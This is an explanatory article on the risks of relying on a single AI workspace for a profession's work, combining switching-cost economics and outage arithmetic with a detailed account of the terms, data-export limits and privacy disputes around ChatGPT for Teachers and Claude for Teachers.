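# Risks when one AI platform carries a whole profession's work

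## How a single platform creates dependence

An AI workspace is an online service in which one AI system helps a person with most of the tasks in a job, such as planning, drafting, marking or checking, analysing, record-keeping and scheduling. AI companies now offer these workspaces to particular professions. Teaching is the clearest example, and some products for American teachers are free. A workspace can save hours of copying between programs, but it also leads a teacher, then a school, and possibly a large part of a profession to rely on one supplier for all of their work. Economists have studied this kind of reliance since the 1980s, mostly in ordinary software, banking and telephone service, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

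### A teacher's week

Suppose a history teacher uses five separate tools. She plans a unit on a lesson-planning site, makes worksheets in an office program, marks essays in a grading tool, records the marks in the student information system (the school's official database of enrolment, attendance, grades and personal records) and writes to parents through a messaging app. The tools aren't connected, so she has to paste the marking criteria from the plan into the grading tool and retype the marks into the database, which is dull and produces mistakes. But she can replace any of the tools without changing the others. If the messaging app doubles its price, she can switch to another and leave her plans and marks where they are.

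In an AI workspace, a teacher describes the unit once. The system drafts the plan, writes worksheets to match, marks the essays against criteria it already has, and enters the marks through a connector, a link that lets an AI assistant read from or act in another program. On Friday afternoon, a scheduled task drafts messages to the parents of pupils whose marks have fallen. The teacher no longer has to copy material between programs, but she also can't replace just the grader, which is now part of the service that holds the plans. Because she no longer handles the material between steps, a misreading of the curriculum in Monday's plan can pass into the worksheets, the marking and the messages. One company sets the price and the privacy terms for the whole week's work, and an outage at that company stops all of it.

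Schools were moving toward single platforms before AI. *Fit for Purpose?* (Boninger and Nichols, 2025), a policy brief on school software, describes learning management systems, such as Canvas, as hubs for course management, curriculum delivery, grading, data reporting and communication. These older hubs mostly stored and passed on work that teachers had done, whereas an AI workspace does some of the work itself.

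### The terms

A platform is a service run by one supplier that people use to do many tasks and reach other tools. Bundling means supplying several products together, so that anyone who takes one also gets the others. Suppliers also steer use through default settings, which apply unless someone changes them.

A switching cost is everything a user loses or spends in moving to another supplier, including money, time, data and retraining. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces all such costs to one source, an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again with a new one. By this test, a teacher who changes platforms faces a switching cost in learning where the new product keeps its question bank, but not in knowing how to write a good exam question, because that skill carries over.

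Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a user with a supplier they would otherwise leave. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) remark that lock-in is "seldom absolute". The useful question for any customer is how bad the service has to get before switching is worthwhile.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. This is different from lock-in, though people often confuse the two. A school could be able to change supplier tomorrow at no cost and still lose today's lessons when its only platform goes down.

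Systems from different suppliers are interoperable if they can exchange data and work together. Data is portable if users can take it out of a service in a form another service can use. A school that can download its lesson plans has portability, but it has interoperability only if another company's grading software can work with those plans without moving them. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to data portability. Most academic research on portability concentrates on that article and the EU rules that followed it, according to *Data Portability Revisited* (2026).

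### How suppliers profit from switching costs

The simplest model has two periods, two identical firms and one customer who needs the product in both periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer's switching cost is s. Neither firm can commit in advance to a second-period price. In Farrell and Klemperer's account, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under c₂ + s in the second period, because even a rival selling at cost can't offset the switching cost. Both firms foresee this, so they compete for the customer in the first period and drive the price down to c₁ − s. Klemperer calls the result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

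Suppose a school district has 1,000 teachers, and each would need ten hours to export files, rebuild templates and learn the menus of a rival workspace. At $40 an hour, switching would cost $400 per teacher, or $400,000 for the district. If the rival is equally good and the district compares costs over a three-year contract, the present supplier can charge up to about $133 more per teacher each year before the district would save money by switching. If the rival charges $60 per teacher each year, the present supplier can charge about $193, more than three times as much, and still keep the district.

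The figure depends as much on how far ahead the district plans as on how many hours the move takes. A district that plans ten years ahead would leave over any extra cost above $40 a year, while one that budgets a single year at a time would accept nearly $400. Cutting the move from ten hours to two and a half lowers the three-year figure to $33.

A supplier whose customers depend on it can do more than raise prices. It can also tighten usage limits, let support decline or claim wider rights over data. Boninger and Nichols give an example from education. In 2023, Google changed its storage limits and began charging for services that had been free. Many universities had to look for funds and storage to keep services such as email running, though many school districts escaped the change. A district that had already moved its files, accounts and laptops to Google had to choose between paying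 and making another move that was just as costly. Boninger and Nichols attribute this lock-in to sunk costs, which is slightly inaccurate. The district stays because leaving would mean spending a similar sum again, whereas the money already spent is gone whatever it decides.

In the two-period model, none of this harms the customer overall. She pays c₁ + c₂ across both periods, the same as she would with no switching cost, because the early discount equals the later overcharge. If this held in practice, a free workspace would fully compensate teachers for later overcharges.

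Klemperer argues that early discounts usually do not make up for later overcharging. Sellers with locked-in customers have less reason to compete for each other's, so they keep some of their profits; he cites Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro's 1988 model among those that reach this result. Sellers also spend on marketing some of the money that should go back to customers as discounts. This pricing also distorts what people buy. For example, a cheap printer with expensive ink leads people to buy more printer than they need and then print too little. In schools, the person who gets the bargain may not be the person who pays later. A teacher starts using a free account, colleagues follow, and some years later the district pays. Farrell and Klemperer accept that early discounts can make up for later overcharging, but they note that this raises questions of fairness unless the locked-in buyers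 are the same people the sellers first competed for.

Switching costs can also create an opening for new suppliers. A supplier that has many existing customers and must charge everyone the same price tends to keep that price high, which leaves room for a newcomer to win people who are just starting out, such as newly qualified teachers. There is also little evidence on the size of the effects. Klemperer found little convincing empirical work on whether switching costs raise profits, though the limited laboratory evidence suggested that they do. The closest parallel to a school district in Farrell and Klemperer's survey is a 1993 study by Shane Greenstein of US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s. The agencies tended to return to their existing vendor, even after Greenstein controlled for other reasons why the two might suit each other. It seems safe to say that switching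 costs raise prices on balance, but not by how much.

Bundling works through a related obstacle that Farrell and Klemperer call "shopping costs", the trouble of dealing with several suppliers at once, even when every price is known and nobody has bought anything yet. Shopping costs encourage firms to offer a full range and put companies that sell only one product at a disadvantage. A rival essay grader has to be enough better to make up for a second login, a second contract and the loss of the information about the class already stored in the workspace.

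### What an AI workspace adds to the cost of leaving

Files and training are the familiar part. An AI workspace adds at least four further things that a departing user has to rebuild.

- Accumulated memory: what the system has retained about a teacher's classes, preferences and past decisions.
- Saved instructions: the prompts, templates and marking rules that a teacher has adjusted over months until the output came out right with one particular model.
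- Connectors: each link to a gradebook or calendar needs permission, a security check and testing, and a new supplier has to go through all of it again.
- Scheduled tasks: they run unattended, so a school may find out what it relied on only when a message fails to go out.

In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that leaving an assistant after years of use means teaching one's preferences again to a system that starts from nothing. They expect switching to be easier where people can take their histories to another provider. The paper is conceptual and offers propositions to test, not measurements. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) argues more broadly that, in software engineering, organisations used to depend on finished programs, but with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) they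 come to depend on one supplier for how they produce the work, including their workflows, knowledge bases and acquired skills. This argument applies fairly well to teaching, because lesson planning and marking are also production, although a teacher's arrangements are much simpler than a software firm's.

Suppliers have started to make it easier to move saved information between platforms, because each wants the others' customers. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes tools Google announced in March 2026 for bringing memories, preferences and chat history from other AI apps into its Gemini assistant. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* covers a similar import feature for Anthropic's Claude. These tools help individuals more than institutions. A regional version of Google's announcement, also titled *Make the switch* (Google, 2026),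 describes its tools as being for consumer accounts, and imported text cannot recreate a connector's permissions or a task scheduled for Fridays.

AI agents could make it easier to change platforms by exporting files and rebuilding templates for the teacher. The ten hours in the district example might shrink a good deal, but an agent cannot carry over memory that the old supplier does not release. Some writers expect AI to end lock-in altogether. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that short-lived agents cost so little to set up that firms can change providers instantly. That is plausible for an agent that starts each job from nothing, but a workspace is attractive because it keeps earlier work.

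Individuals still seem fairly free to switch platforms. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task. The rest may simply prefer one product, so the figure does not measure lock-in. Some businesses switch entirely when the saving is large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek.

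People often do not choose the AI products they use at work. Zou found that only 28% of people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan had bought it themselves; an employer or school had provided it to the rest. A teacher who is unhappy with a product provided this way may be unable to leave it without persuading the district to change it.

### Lock-in and safety

Switching costs may also affect how much care a supplier takes. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) models an AI vendor, an organisation that deploys the vendor's system, and a regulator who penalises the vendor for harm when there is evidence of it. The deploying organisation could be a school district.

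The vendor moves first, deciding how open to inspection the system will be (t) and how much effort to put into preventing harm (e). The customer adopts the system if t meets a fixed procurement standard, then decides how closely to monitor it (m). Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk with no preventive effort. Evidence emerges with probability 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much inspection and monitoring each help to uncover a problem.

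Monitoring costs money, and in the model the customer does it to get recourse, such as compensation. The central assumption is that a switching cost of s cuts the recoverable share of the customer's loss from δ to δ/(1 + s), since a customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave has little bargaining power. Evidence is then worth less to the customer, who monitors less. As a result, the regulator sees less evidence, the vendor's expected penalty falls, and the vendor spends less on prevention. The vendor still meets the procurement standard, because otherwise it would lose the sale, so its paperwork looks as good as before.

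In the worked example, θ is 0.6, the procurement standard is 0.2 and the other basic parameters are 1. When the switching cost s is 9, the customer keeps a tenth of its recourse and the probability of harm is 0.37. Lowering s to 1 lets the customer keep half its recourse and reduces the probability of harm to 0.27. With a strong independent audit as well, the vendor prevents all the harm.

Burnat and Davidson present these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates, and their model is static, with a single vendor. Two of its features limit how far it applies to schools. First, the customer adopts any system that meets the standard, without considering how hard it will be to leave, so the model omits the early competition for customers that is central to Klemperer's account. Second, the vendor never loses the customer afterwards. Penalties are therefore its only incentive for prevention,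 and when they are zero, the model gives zero prevention at every level of switching cost. The result therefore applies to settings where a regulator acts on what customers find. Elsewhere, the argument would have to rest on the threat of lost sales, which lock-in would also weaken.

### The arithmetic of outages

Suppose that each of the teacher's five tools is down 0.5% of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that at least one is down at a given moment is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. The chance that all five are down is 0.005⁵, about three in a trillion. A single platform with the same reliability is down 0.5% of the time and takes all five tasks with it. Over a working year of 36 forty-hour weeks, the comparison comes out like this:

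| In 1,440 working hours | Five independent tools | One platform |
|---|---|---|
| At least one task stopped | about 36 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Two or more tasks stopped | about 21 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| All five tasks stopped | practically never | 7.2 hours |
| Total task-hours lost | 36 | 36 |

The total loss is the same with five separate tools as with one platform, but whether scattered failures or a single shared one is worse depends on the work. A teacher whose grading tool fails can plan lessons until it comes back, so scattered failures disrupt her work little. But when each task depends on the one before it, any single failure holds everything up. At the end of term, for example, teachers need marks to complete records, and records to write reports to parents. Five tools would then stop the work about five times as often as one platform.

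The stronger argument against a single platform is that an outage leaves teachers with no colleagues to borrow from. If schools use a mixture of tools, a teacher whose system is down can borrow a worksheet from someone whose system is working, and a neighbouring school can help out. If they all use the same platform, everyone stops in the same hour, and exam boards and parents then face the backlog from all the schools at once.

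Both columns rest on generous assumptions. Five differently branded tools may rent the same cloud servers or call the same AI model, and then they fail together too. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) warns that industries as different as finance, healthcare and education may come to rely on the same few AI providers, with few backups. Such shared reliance would bring the first column's results closer to the second's. On the other hand, a large supplier may well run a better service than five small ones. A platform that is down 0.1% of the time would lose one-fifth as many task-hours as the table shows.

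### The case for one platform

Schools have good reasons to consolidate. Boninger and Nichols, who are generally critical of school platforms, cite a count by Learn Platform, a subsidiary of the company behind Canvas. It found that 436 American school districts used an average of more than 2,700 products each in the 2023–24 school year. No district can read that many privacy policies properly. Vetting takes staff with time and expertise, which poorer districts lack, and teachers use unapproved products anyway. A single platform with one contract and a completed privacy review may protect pupils better than hundreds of unreviewed products.

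Using a single platform also reduces training. Suppliers keep changing their products, often with little regard for the school calendar, and each change means retraining teachers and repairing links to other systems. Shared context saves some effort too, because a teacher doesn't have to explain the essay question to a system that drafted the unit plan.

It is harder to judge whether relying on a single platform makes records more secure. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 4.9% with five independent suppliers and 1% with a single platform. But a breach at one of the five exposes only part of the records, while a breach at the single platform can expose all of them. A single platform is also easier to inspect, though attackers have more to gain from breaching it.

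Size can also help the buyer. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large enterprise users can have notable influence over AI providers. A district negotiating one contract for all its teachers has more bargaining power than a teacher choosing an app. It has most of that power before it signs, and much less once 1,000 teachers have moved their work onto the platform.

The main dispute is over which of these benefits require a single supplier. A single contract and a single security review do require one. Shared context and an end to retyping would also be possible with tools from different companies if those tools could read the same plans and marks. School software often cannot do this, and Boninger and Nichols report that educators who want systems that work together are led to buy integrated suites instead of the products best suited to their teaching.

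### Six ways the arrangement can fail

- Worse terms: the supplier raises its price, cuts back what was free or widens its use of data, within the room that switching costs allow.
- Outage: the service stops, and every task and every colleague stops with it.
- Breach: an intruder gets into one supplier and reaches the records of many schools or practices together.
- Supplier exit: the company goes bankrupt, withdraws the product or loses the right to supply it, and customers have to move on someone else's timetable. The $400 a teacher then buys no saving at all.
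- Shared error: many users make the same mistake at once because they rely on the same or similar models. No alarm goes off, and a colleague's second opinion may come from the system that made the mistake.
- Lost skill: people who have stopped planning or marking for themselves become worse at it. That makes an outage harder to ride out and a shared error harder to notice, and it adds a switching cost that no export file can reduce.

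## Free AI workspaces for American teachers

OpenAI and Anthropic give American schoolteachers free workspaces that come close to the history teacher's single platform. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025. Anthropic followed with Claude for Teachers in July 2026 and added a version for whole school districts that August. Both serve staff in K–12 schools (kindergarten through high school). The companies' promises are easy to find, but the products are so new that there is little evidence of what happens when a district tries to leave.

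### What the workspaces cover

At first, ChatGPT for Teachers was mostly the ordinary product with stronger privacy terms. OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) lists features including file uploads, a memory for details such as grade level and curriculum, links to Google Drive, Microsoft 365 and the design program Canva, and projects that colleagues can share. Teachers can also make custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that follow standing instructions. The K–12 Educator plugin, an add-on for district accounts, later provided more specialised help. According to OpenAI's *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026), the plugin adapts materials for different pupils and works from local academic standards.

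Claude for Teachers has included "skills" from the start. These are packaged instructions, supplied by Anthropic, that the model follows for a particular job. They cover lesson planning and differentiation, which means adapting a lesson to pupils at different levels. Learning Commons, an education organisation that grew out of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, helped write them. A teacher who asks for differentiation gets a plan covering three levels of proficiency and a separate worksheet for each. The product also includes Cowork, an agent that carries out longer jobs alone. In Anthropic's example, it reads each day's exit tickets (short answers that pupils hand in at the end of a lesson) at 4pm and adjusts the next day's plan.

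| Task | ChatGPT for Teachers | Claude for Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans and materials; local standards through the plugin | Plans and materials from state standards and two published curricula |
| Differentiation | Through the plugin | Built-in skill |
| Analysis of class data | Data tools; the plugin adds insights | Reads de-identified test results, exit tickets and notes |
| Scheduled jobs | Trial of agents in April 2026 | Yes, through Cowork |
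| Shared workspace | Yes, within one district | Yes, in district accounts |
| Connectors | Google Drive, Microsoft 365, Canva and others | Nine classroom tools at launch, and others |
| Official records | No link in the launch list | No link in the launch list |
| Student accounts | None | None |

It is less clear what teachers can schedule in ChatGPT. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which can run on a schedule, and Reworked reported that the trial included the Teachers plan. Use was free until 6 May, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Workspace Agents Launch in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) lists general access for the Business, Enterprise and Edu (educational institution) plans, but not for the Teachers plan.

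Reworked also reported that OpenAI plans to phase out custom GPTs in favour of agents. Five months earlier, the company had encouraged teachers to build shared templates with custom GPTs. Teachers who did so may have to convert or rebuild those templates, even if they stay with OpenAI.

The last two rows of the table matter most for dependence. Neither company's launch announcement lists a connection to a student information system, so a teacher will normally still enter marks in the official database herself. If either workspace shut down overnight, the school would still have its enrolment lists, attendance and grades. Pupils don't log in to the workspaces, so their assignments and class messages stay in other software. Anthropic bars users under 18, while OpenAI says student accounts may come later.

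### The terms

According to OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT for Teachers*, staff of an accredited American school or district, including administrators, qualify for the product. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* sets a similar rule, requiring applicants to have a school email address, prove their job and verify again from time to time. Access therefore depends on the employer as well as the supplier.

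Both companies have lengthened their free periods. OpenAI first offered free use through June 2027 and now offers it through June 2028. Anthropic first promised at least a year of free access to people who signed up by the end of June 2027. In November 2026 it extended free access through 30 July 2028 for everyone eligible.

Neither company has named a price for use after that. OpenAI says that it may introduce charges, with the goal of "keeping the plan affordable for educators", and that it will give notice. Langreo (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*, quotes Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, as hoping to keep the product free. He added that the education team "doesn't have revenue goals".

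Under its standard contract, the *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason, or change its published rates or terms, on 30 days' notice. The contract limits each side's liability for most losses to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more, so the limit for a free account is $100. Unless a district has negotiated firmer terms, the contract doesn't guarantee the 2028 date, though Anthropic would be embarrassed to break that public commitment.

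Anthropic's promise about training is stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic's contract forbids it to train models on what teachers submit or receive. OpenAI doesn't train on this material by default, but its *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* says an administrator may be able to opt in to sharing an account's data to improve OpenAI's models.

District administrators have considerable power in both products. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers*, a guide to its data terms, says they choose which models, features and connectors teachers can use. The district's primary owner, its top administrator, can also turn on a tool for reading or deleting any member's chats, files and projects. Administrators of OpenAI's product may have similar access to prompts, uploads and conversation history, so a teacher's employer may be able to read her planning notes even if the supplier never does.

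### From a teacher's account to the district's

Many teachers will have signed up alone, months before their district did. Each company lets a district that controls an email domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) bring those teachers into one managed workspace. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) presents this as a benefit because one privacy agreement then covers everybody. It also forces teachers who have already built things in their own accounts to move.

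Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district*, an administrator starts a 30-day window, and everyone with a Claude account on the domain gets a notice. A teacher can transfer what she can, start afresh or do nothing. If she does nothing, Anthropic closes her account at the deadline and deletes it with its contents. Other users whose accounts close this way get an emailed link to download their data, but according to Anthropic's *Respond to an Enterprise domain claim on your Claude account*, Claude for Teachers users don't, so they have to export their data before the deadline.

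Even a teacher who acts in time loses part of her set-up. Anthropic's *Move your personal Claude account to a Team or Enterprise organization* lists what can be transferred from personal accounts generally. Chats, most projects, uploaded files and memory can move, subject to the organisation's settings, but custom skills, Claude Docs, app connections and scheduled Cowork tasks cannot. The move can't be undone. The teacher also can't choose which chats transfer, so her employer gains access to all that do.

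This move is between two accounts at the same company, with the same models and menus. Moving to a rival would be harder, and a rival is unlikely to carry over scheduled tasks when Anthropic doesn't transfer them between its own accounts.

Work in these AI workspaces is also harder to keep than worksheets saved on a teacher's own laptop. Anthropic ties chats and projects to an email address and can't transfer them to another, so a teacher who moves to a neighbouring district and gets a new school address can't bring them with her. OpenAI restricts each teacher workspace to a single district, and if a district claims its domain, other teacher workspaces on that domain can become inaccessible.

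### What a departing district can take

Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), a district that left in the spring of 2028, before any charges began, would have 30 days after its contract ended to request a copy of all the data it had submitted. Anthropic would have to delete its own copies within the same 30 days, with exceptions such as legal duties and disputes.

The everyday export tool is narrower than the contractual right. Anthropic's *Export your organization's data* describes an export of conversations and user data that only the primary owner can run. The export leaves out anything already deleted, and the download link expires after 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, individual members can export their chats if an owner allows it, but not the contents of files they uploaded. A careful district would therefore ask explicitly for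 the uploaded files before the 30 days run out.

OpenAI's rules on exporting data are less clear. *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says users can export from the settings menu on Free, Plus, Pro and eligible Edu plans, but not on Business or Enterprise. It doesn't place the Teachers plan in either group. OpenAI's notice for managed accounts does cover Teachers, and says administrators may be able to export users' data.

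The Edu plan is the closest one with detailed export instructions. According to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, exporting is off until a workspace owner enables it. A member then receives their conversations in JSON, a format designed for software to read, and possibly the files used in them. The member can upload the JSON file to another ChatGPT account as reference material for one conversation, but this doesn't restore the old chats.

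| What teachers have built | Leaving Claude | Leaving ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson files | Download; Claude Docs export to Word, PDF or Markdown | Edu exports can include files used in chats |
| Chat history | Primary owner can export it; members can if allowed | Administrators may be able to export it; Edu members can if allowed |
| Memory | In the copy offered when a personal account closes; not listed for organisations | Not listed in the Edu export |
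| Skills and custom assistants | Skills download one at a time | GPTs not listed in the Edu export; copy the instructions by hand |
| Scheduled tasks | Save the output, then rebuild | Rebuild |
| Connectors | Approve and connect again | Approve and connect again |

Finished lessons, which teachers value most, are the easiest to move to another platform because a unit plan saved in Word opens without the AI tool that made it. Anthropic's teaching skills are fairly portable too, since Learning Commons publishes them openly for developers to use with any language model. A teacher's custom skill is mostly written instructions, so she can move it as well, but she may have to adjust it until the new model produces work she likes.

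Teachers who switch platforms lose some of the setup around their lessons, namely the permissions, the task schedule and part of the system's memory. Rebuilding it might take an hour or two for a teacher who mainly asks for worksheets. It could easily take a summer for a district that has set up single sign-on (one login for every service), hundreds of shared projects and a training programme. These are guesses, because there seems to be no published account of a district making the move.

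Schools face a smaller version of the problem whenever a teacher resigns. According to Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*, colleagues lose access to the departed member's private projects and chats, including shared chats, but shared projects remain. On the organisation plans covered by OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, projects and custom GPTs pass to a workspace owner, but the member's conversations don't. A maths department could therefore lose a teaching unit kept only in one teacher's chat history when that teacher leaves.

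### Rivals that also plug in

MagicSchool and Brisk Teaching had offered AI tools to teachers for a couple of years when OpenAI released its own product for them. In *ChatGPT for Teachers*, Langreo (2025) reports that MagicSchool's chief executive, Adeel Khan, called the new product helpful but "very different from building for teachers from the start". Brisk's chief executive, Arman Jaffer, argued that a school product has to improve pupils' work as well as save time. Eight months later, both companies' tools appeared as connectors in Claude for Teachers.

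Two partners, Brisk and Diffit, now compete with the workspace they plug into. Brisk's connector creates lessons that match academic standards, as does Anthropic's planning skill. Diffit adapts materials for different pupils, and so does the differentiation skill.

Connectors appeal to the specialists because teachers dislike juggling logins, and a connector puts MagicSchool in front of people who might otherwise never open it. But if teachers begin every task in Claude, the specialist becomes just one of the options Anthropic offers. Anthropic could later improve its own skill until few people need the partner's, or remove the connector. Neither is known to have happened to any partner. In a district account, connectors are also off by default, so an administrator has to enable each one.

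Connectors can make it easier for teachers to leave Claude. Slides stored in Canva remain there if a teacher stops using Claude, and an open protocol lets other assistants use connectors of this kind. But a lesson made through a connector depends on two suppliers, and Anthropic disclaims responsibility for third-party features in its terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Learning Commons' Knowledge Graph, a database of state standards, the smaller skills within each standard, and the order in which pupils usually learn them. Switching between the two companies' products is easier because neither company owns the data that links lessons to state standards. But a mistake in the database could affect lessons made with either product, so a district that uses both to reduce risk has less protection than it may think.

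### District leaders and student data

The most effective criticism of Claude for Teachers was that it reached teachers without their districts' agreement. Anthropic marketed the July version directly to teachers and told districts that they had nothing to set up. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, welcomed the extra competition but told Langreo that the company had "completely skip[ped] over the role of district leaders". Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, described a wider pattern to a US Senate committee. Her testimony, *The Future of K12 Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Mote, 2026), calls generative AI an "arrival technology", one that reaches classrooms through personal use before any school has evaluated it.

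The omission was serious because of student privacy. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on pupils' education records, governs schools and districts, so a software company can't simply declare itself compliant, as Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center pointed out to Langreo. A district has to decide which legal exception allows the company to see the records, or whether parents must consent. Teachers can very rarely give that permission themselves. Yet in Anthropic's launch examples, teachers uploaded class rosters, test data and attendance.

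Anthropic conceded the point in stages. Bent replied that teachers should always follow district policy and that a district version was coming. On 21 July the company added a note that district and state policies determine whether teachers may use educational data. On 28 August, the day it released the district version, it replaced the examples with ones that use de-identified data, which nobody can reasonably link to a particular child. It also stated that identifiable information requires authorisation from a school or district, so an individual teacher without it should now leave such information out.

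That still leaves teachers with the tedious job of removing names. Benjamin Riley, founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, complains in its *Why is Claude for Teachers?* that the product protects privacy only if teachers anonymise their data every time. He also cites an essay by an administrator whose district is banning the product. OpenAI's contracts leave schools with legal work too. A student-data agreement it signed in December (OpenAI, 2025) makes the customer responsible for obtaining any consents the law requires.

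The correction also affects dependence. Analysing individual pupils' progress is among the most useful things a workspace can do, but a teacher can do it conveniently only after the district has signed up. The privacy rules therefore push teachers towards district accounts. A district is a better-informed customer than a single teacher, but a teacher using its account has less freedom to leave.

### New teachers

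Dylan Kane, a middle-school maths teacher in Colorado, told Langreo that AI tools help skilled teachers a little but "risk de-skilling newer teachers". Kane had experimented with ordinary Claude but hadn't yet tried the teachers' version. Riley had, and asked it for a lesson on the civil rights movement. Riley said the result was so bland that only an expert teacher could have made it work. If that is typical, the tool is least useful to inexperienced teachers, who are the most likely to rely on it.

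Sandra Liu Huang, the president of Learning Commons, responded to Kane's doubts about quality by saying that its database gives the model precise links between skills that it would otherwise guess, and that a single teacher would struggle to keep track of them all for every pupil. This is a good reason to expect the plans to improve, but the worry about skill remains, because a novice who receives a correct sequence may never learn to work one out. Anthropic is studying teachers' well-being and practice in a pilot in Detroit's public schools, which may help, but research on skill loss in other occupations currently offers firmer evidence than either side has about teachers.

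### Why the products are free

Riley describes the usual strategy in technology as "acquire users first and monetize later", and argues that companies want pupils and teachers to get used to their product. Klemperer's theory predicts a free period followed by higher prices in a market with switching costs. But Riley also thinks there is very little money to be made in education, and is puzzled that Anthropic, which is so focused on business customers, would bother with it.

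Bent's answer about revenue goals may well be sincere, but it describes one team in 2026. A different team could set prices in 2028, as universities learned when Google began charging for services that had been free. The two extensions of the free period don't settle what the company intends, because a company would extend it whether it wanted to lock in teachers, help them, or avoid losing them to a competitor.

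Riley also called ChatGPT for Teachers a "big digital nothingburger" and found nothing in Claude for Teachers to distinguish it from OpenAI's or Google's products. Such similarity would be reassuring, because a teacher who changed supplier would have little to relearn, and no company could charge much more than its competitors.

### The teachers' union

The American Federation of Teachers, one of the country's large teaching unions, has chosen to work with AI suppliers. It is developing what it calls a gold standard for safety and privacy in K–12 education, and Anthropic is working with the union to align the company's terms with that standard. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, praised Anthropic in the launch announcement for committing to the principles. Riley mocked the endorsement because of what the launch examples encouraged teachers to upload.

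The union also trains teachers through its National Academy for AI Instruction, which has OpenAI as its founding partner and aims to reach 400,000 educators in five years. The union works with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic but not with Google, according to KEYT's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers, joining OpenAI and Google*, a story by the education news service Chalkbeat. But Weingarten has called for a ban on AI tools that pupils use directly in elementary grades.

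A union can press for terms that no individual teacher could obtain, but it may be less well placed to tell teachers to leave a company that helps run its training. Anthropic describes the guidance it created with the union and Teach For America as independent of any particular model, so what teachers learn from it should remain useful if they switch platforms.

### How much teachers depend on them so far

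In August 2026, OpenAI was working with more than 100 K–12 organisations in 30 states and giving free access and training to over 300,000 educators and staff, according to its *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026). The company also announced a privacy agreement covering 16 states, which lets districts adopt the product without negotiating individually. OpenAI elsewhere equates 400,000 educators with about a tenth of American teachers. By that measure, 300,000 teachers would be about 7.5% of the profession, but OpenAI's count includes some people who don't teach.

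Teachers can have access to an AI system without depending on it, and OpenAI's usage count doesn't suggest that the profession would stop work if ChatGPT went down. OpenAI counted more than 1.9 million messages from educators about time-saving tasks between 1 January and 16 July 2026. About 900,000 were about report cards and progress reports, 800,000 were about lesson planning, and over 100,000 each were about plans for substitute teachers and teacher evaluations. If they all came from the nearly 150,000 staff in OpenAI's first partner districts, that would be about 13 messages each in 28 weeks, or roughly one every two weeks. However, the count omits other kinds of use, and an average can hide a few people who rely on the system every day.

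Some teachers have begun to build resources that would be awkward to move to another platform. OpenAI describes an elementary music teacher in Fairfax, Virginia, who loaded a curriculum, grading policies, district rules and a personal teaching approach into ChatGPT to make a planning aid for the whole year. Township High School District 211 in Illinois trained everyone from librarians to switchboard operators in what one of its staff called "one protected environment". OpenAI chose these success stories about its own product, so they show that such reliance exists but not how common it is.

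In surveys, most teachers report using AI. In July 2025, 61% of teachers told the EdWeek Research Center that they used AI tools in the classroom at least a little, up from 34% in December 2023. A Gallup survey reported by Government Technology put the share at about six in ten for the 2024–25 school year, and weekly users estimated that they saved 5.9 hours a week. Mote cites a higher figure, about 85%, from the Center for Democracy and Technology. These surveys cover any AI tool, so none measures reliance on one supplier.

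Teachers also showed no sign of settling on a single product before these workspaces appeared. The average educator used 50 digital tools in the 2024–25 school year, according to a report by Instructure, the company behind Canvas, quoted by Mote. The figure predates both workspaces, so it doesn't reflect any tools teachers have dropped since, but it shows how many tools a single platform would have to replace.

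The harms of lock-in remain predictions here. Neither company has yet charged a teacher for these plans, and districts can still choose among several suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Khan Academy and the specialist companies. Google has made a deal with Utah's state education board to bring its Gemini assistant to every K–12 school in the state.

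## Gemini inside Google Classroom

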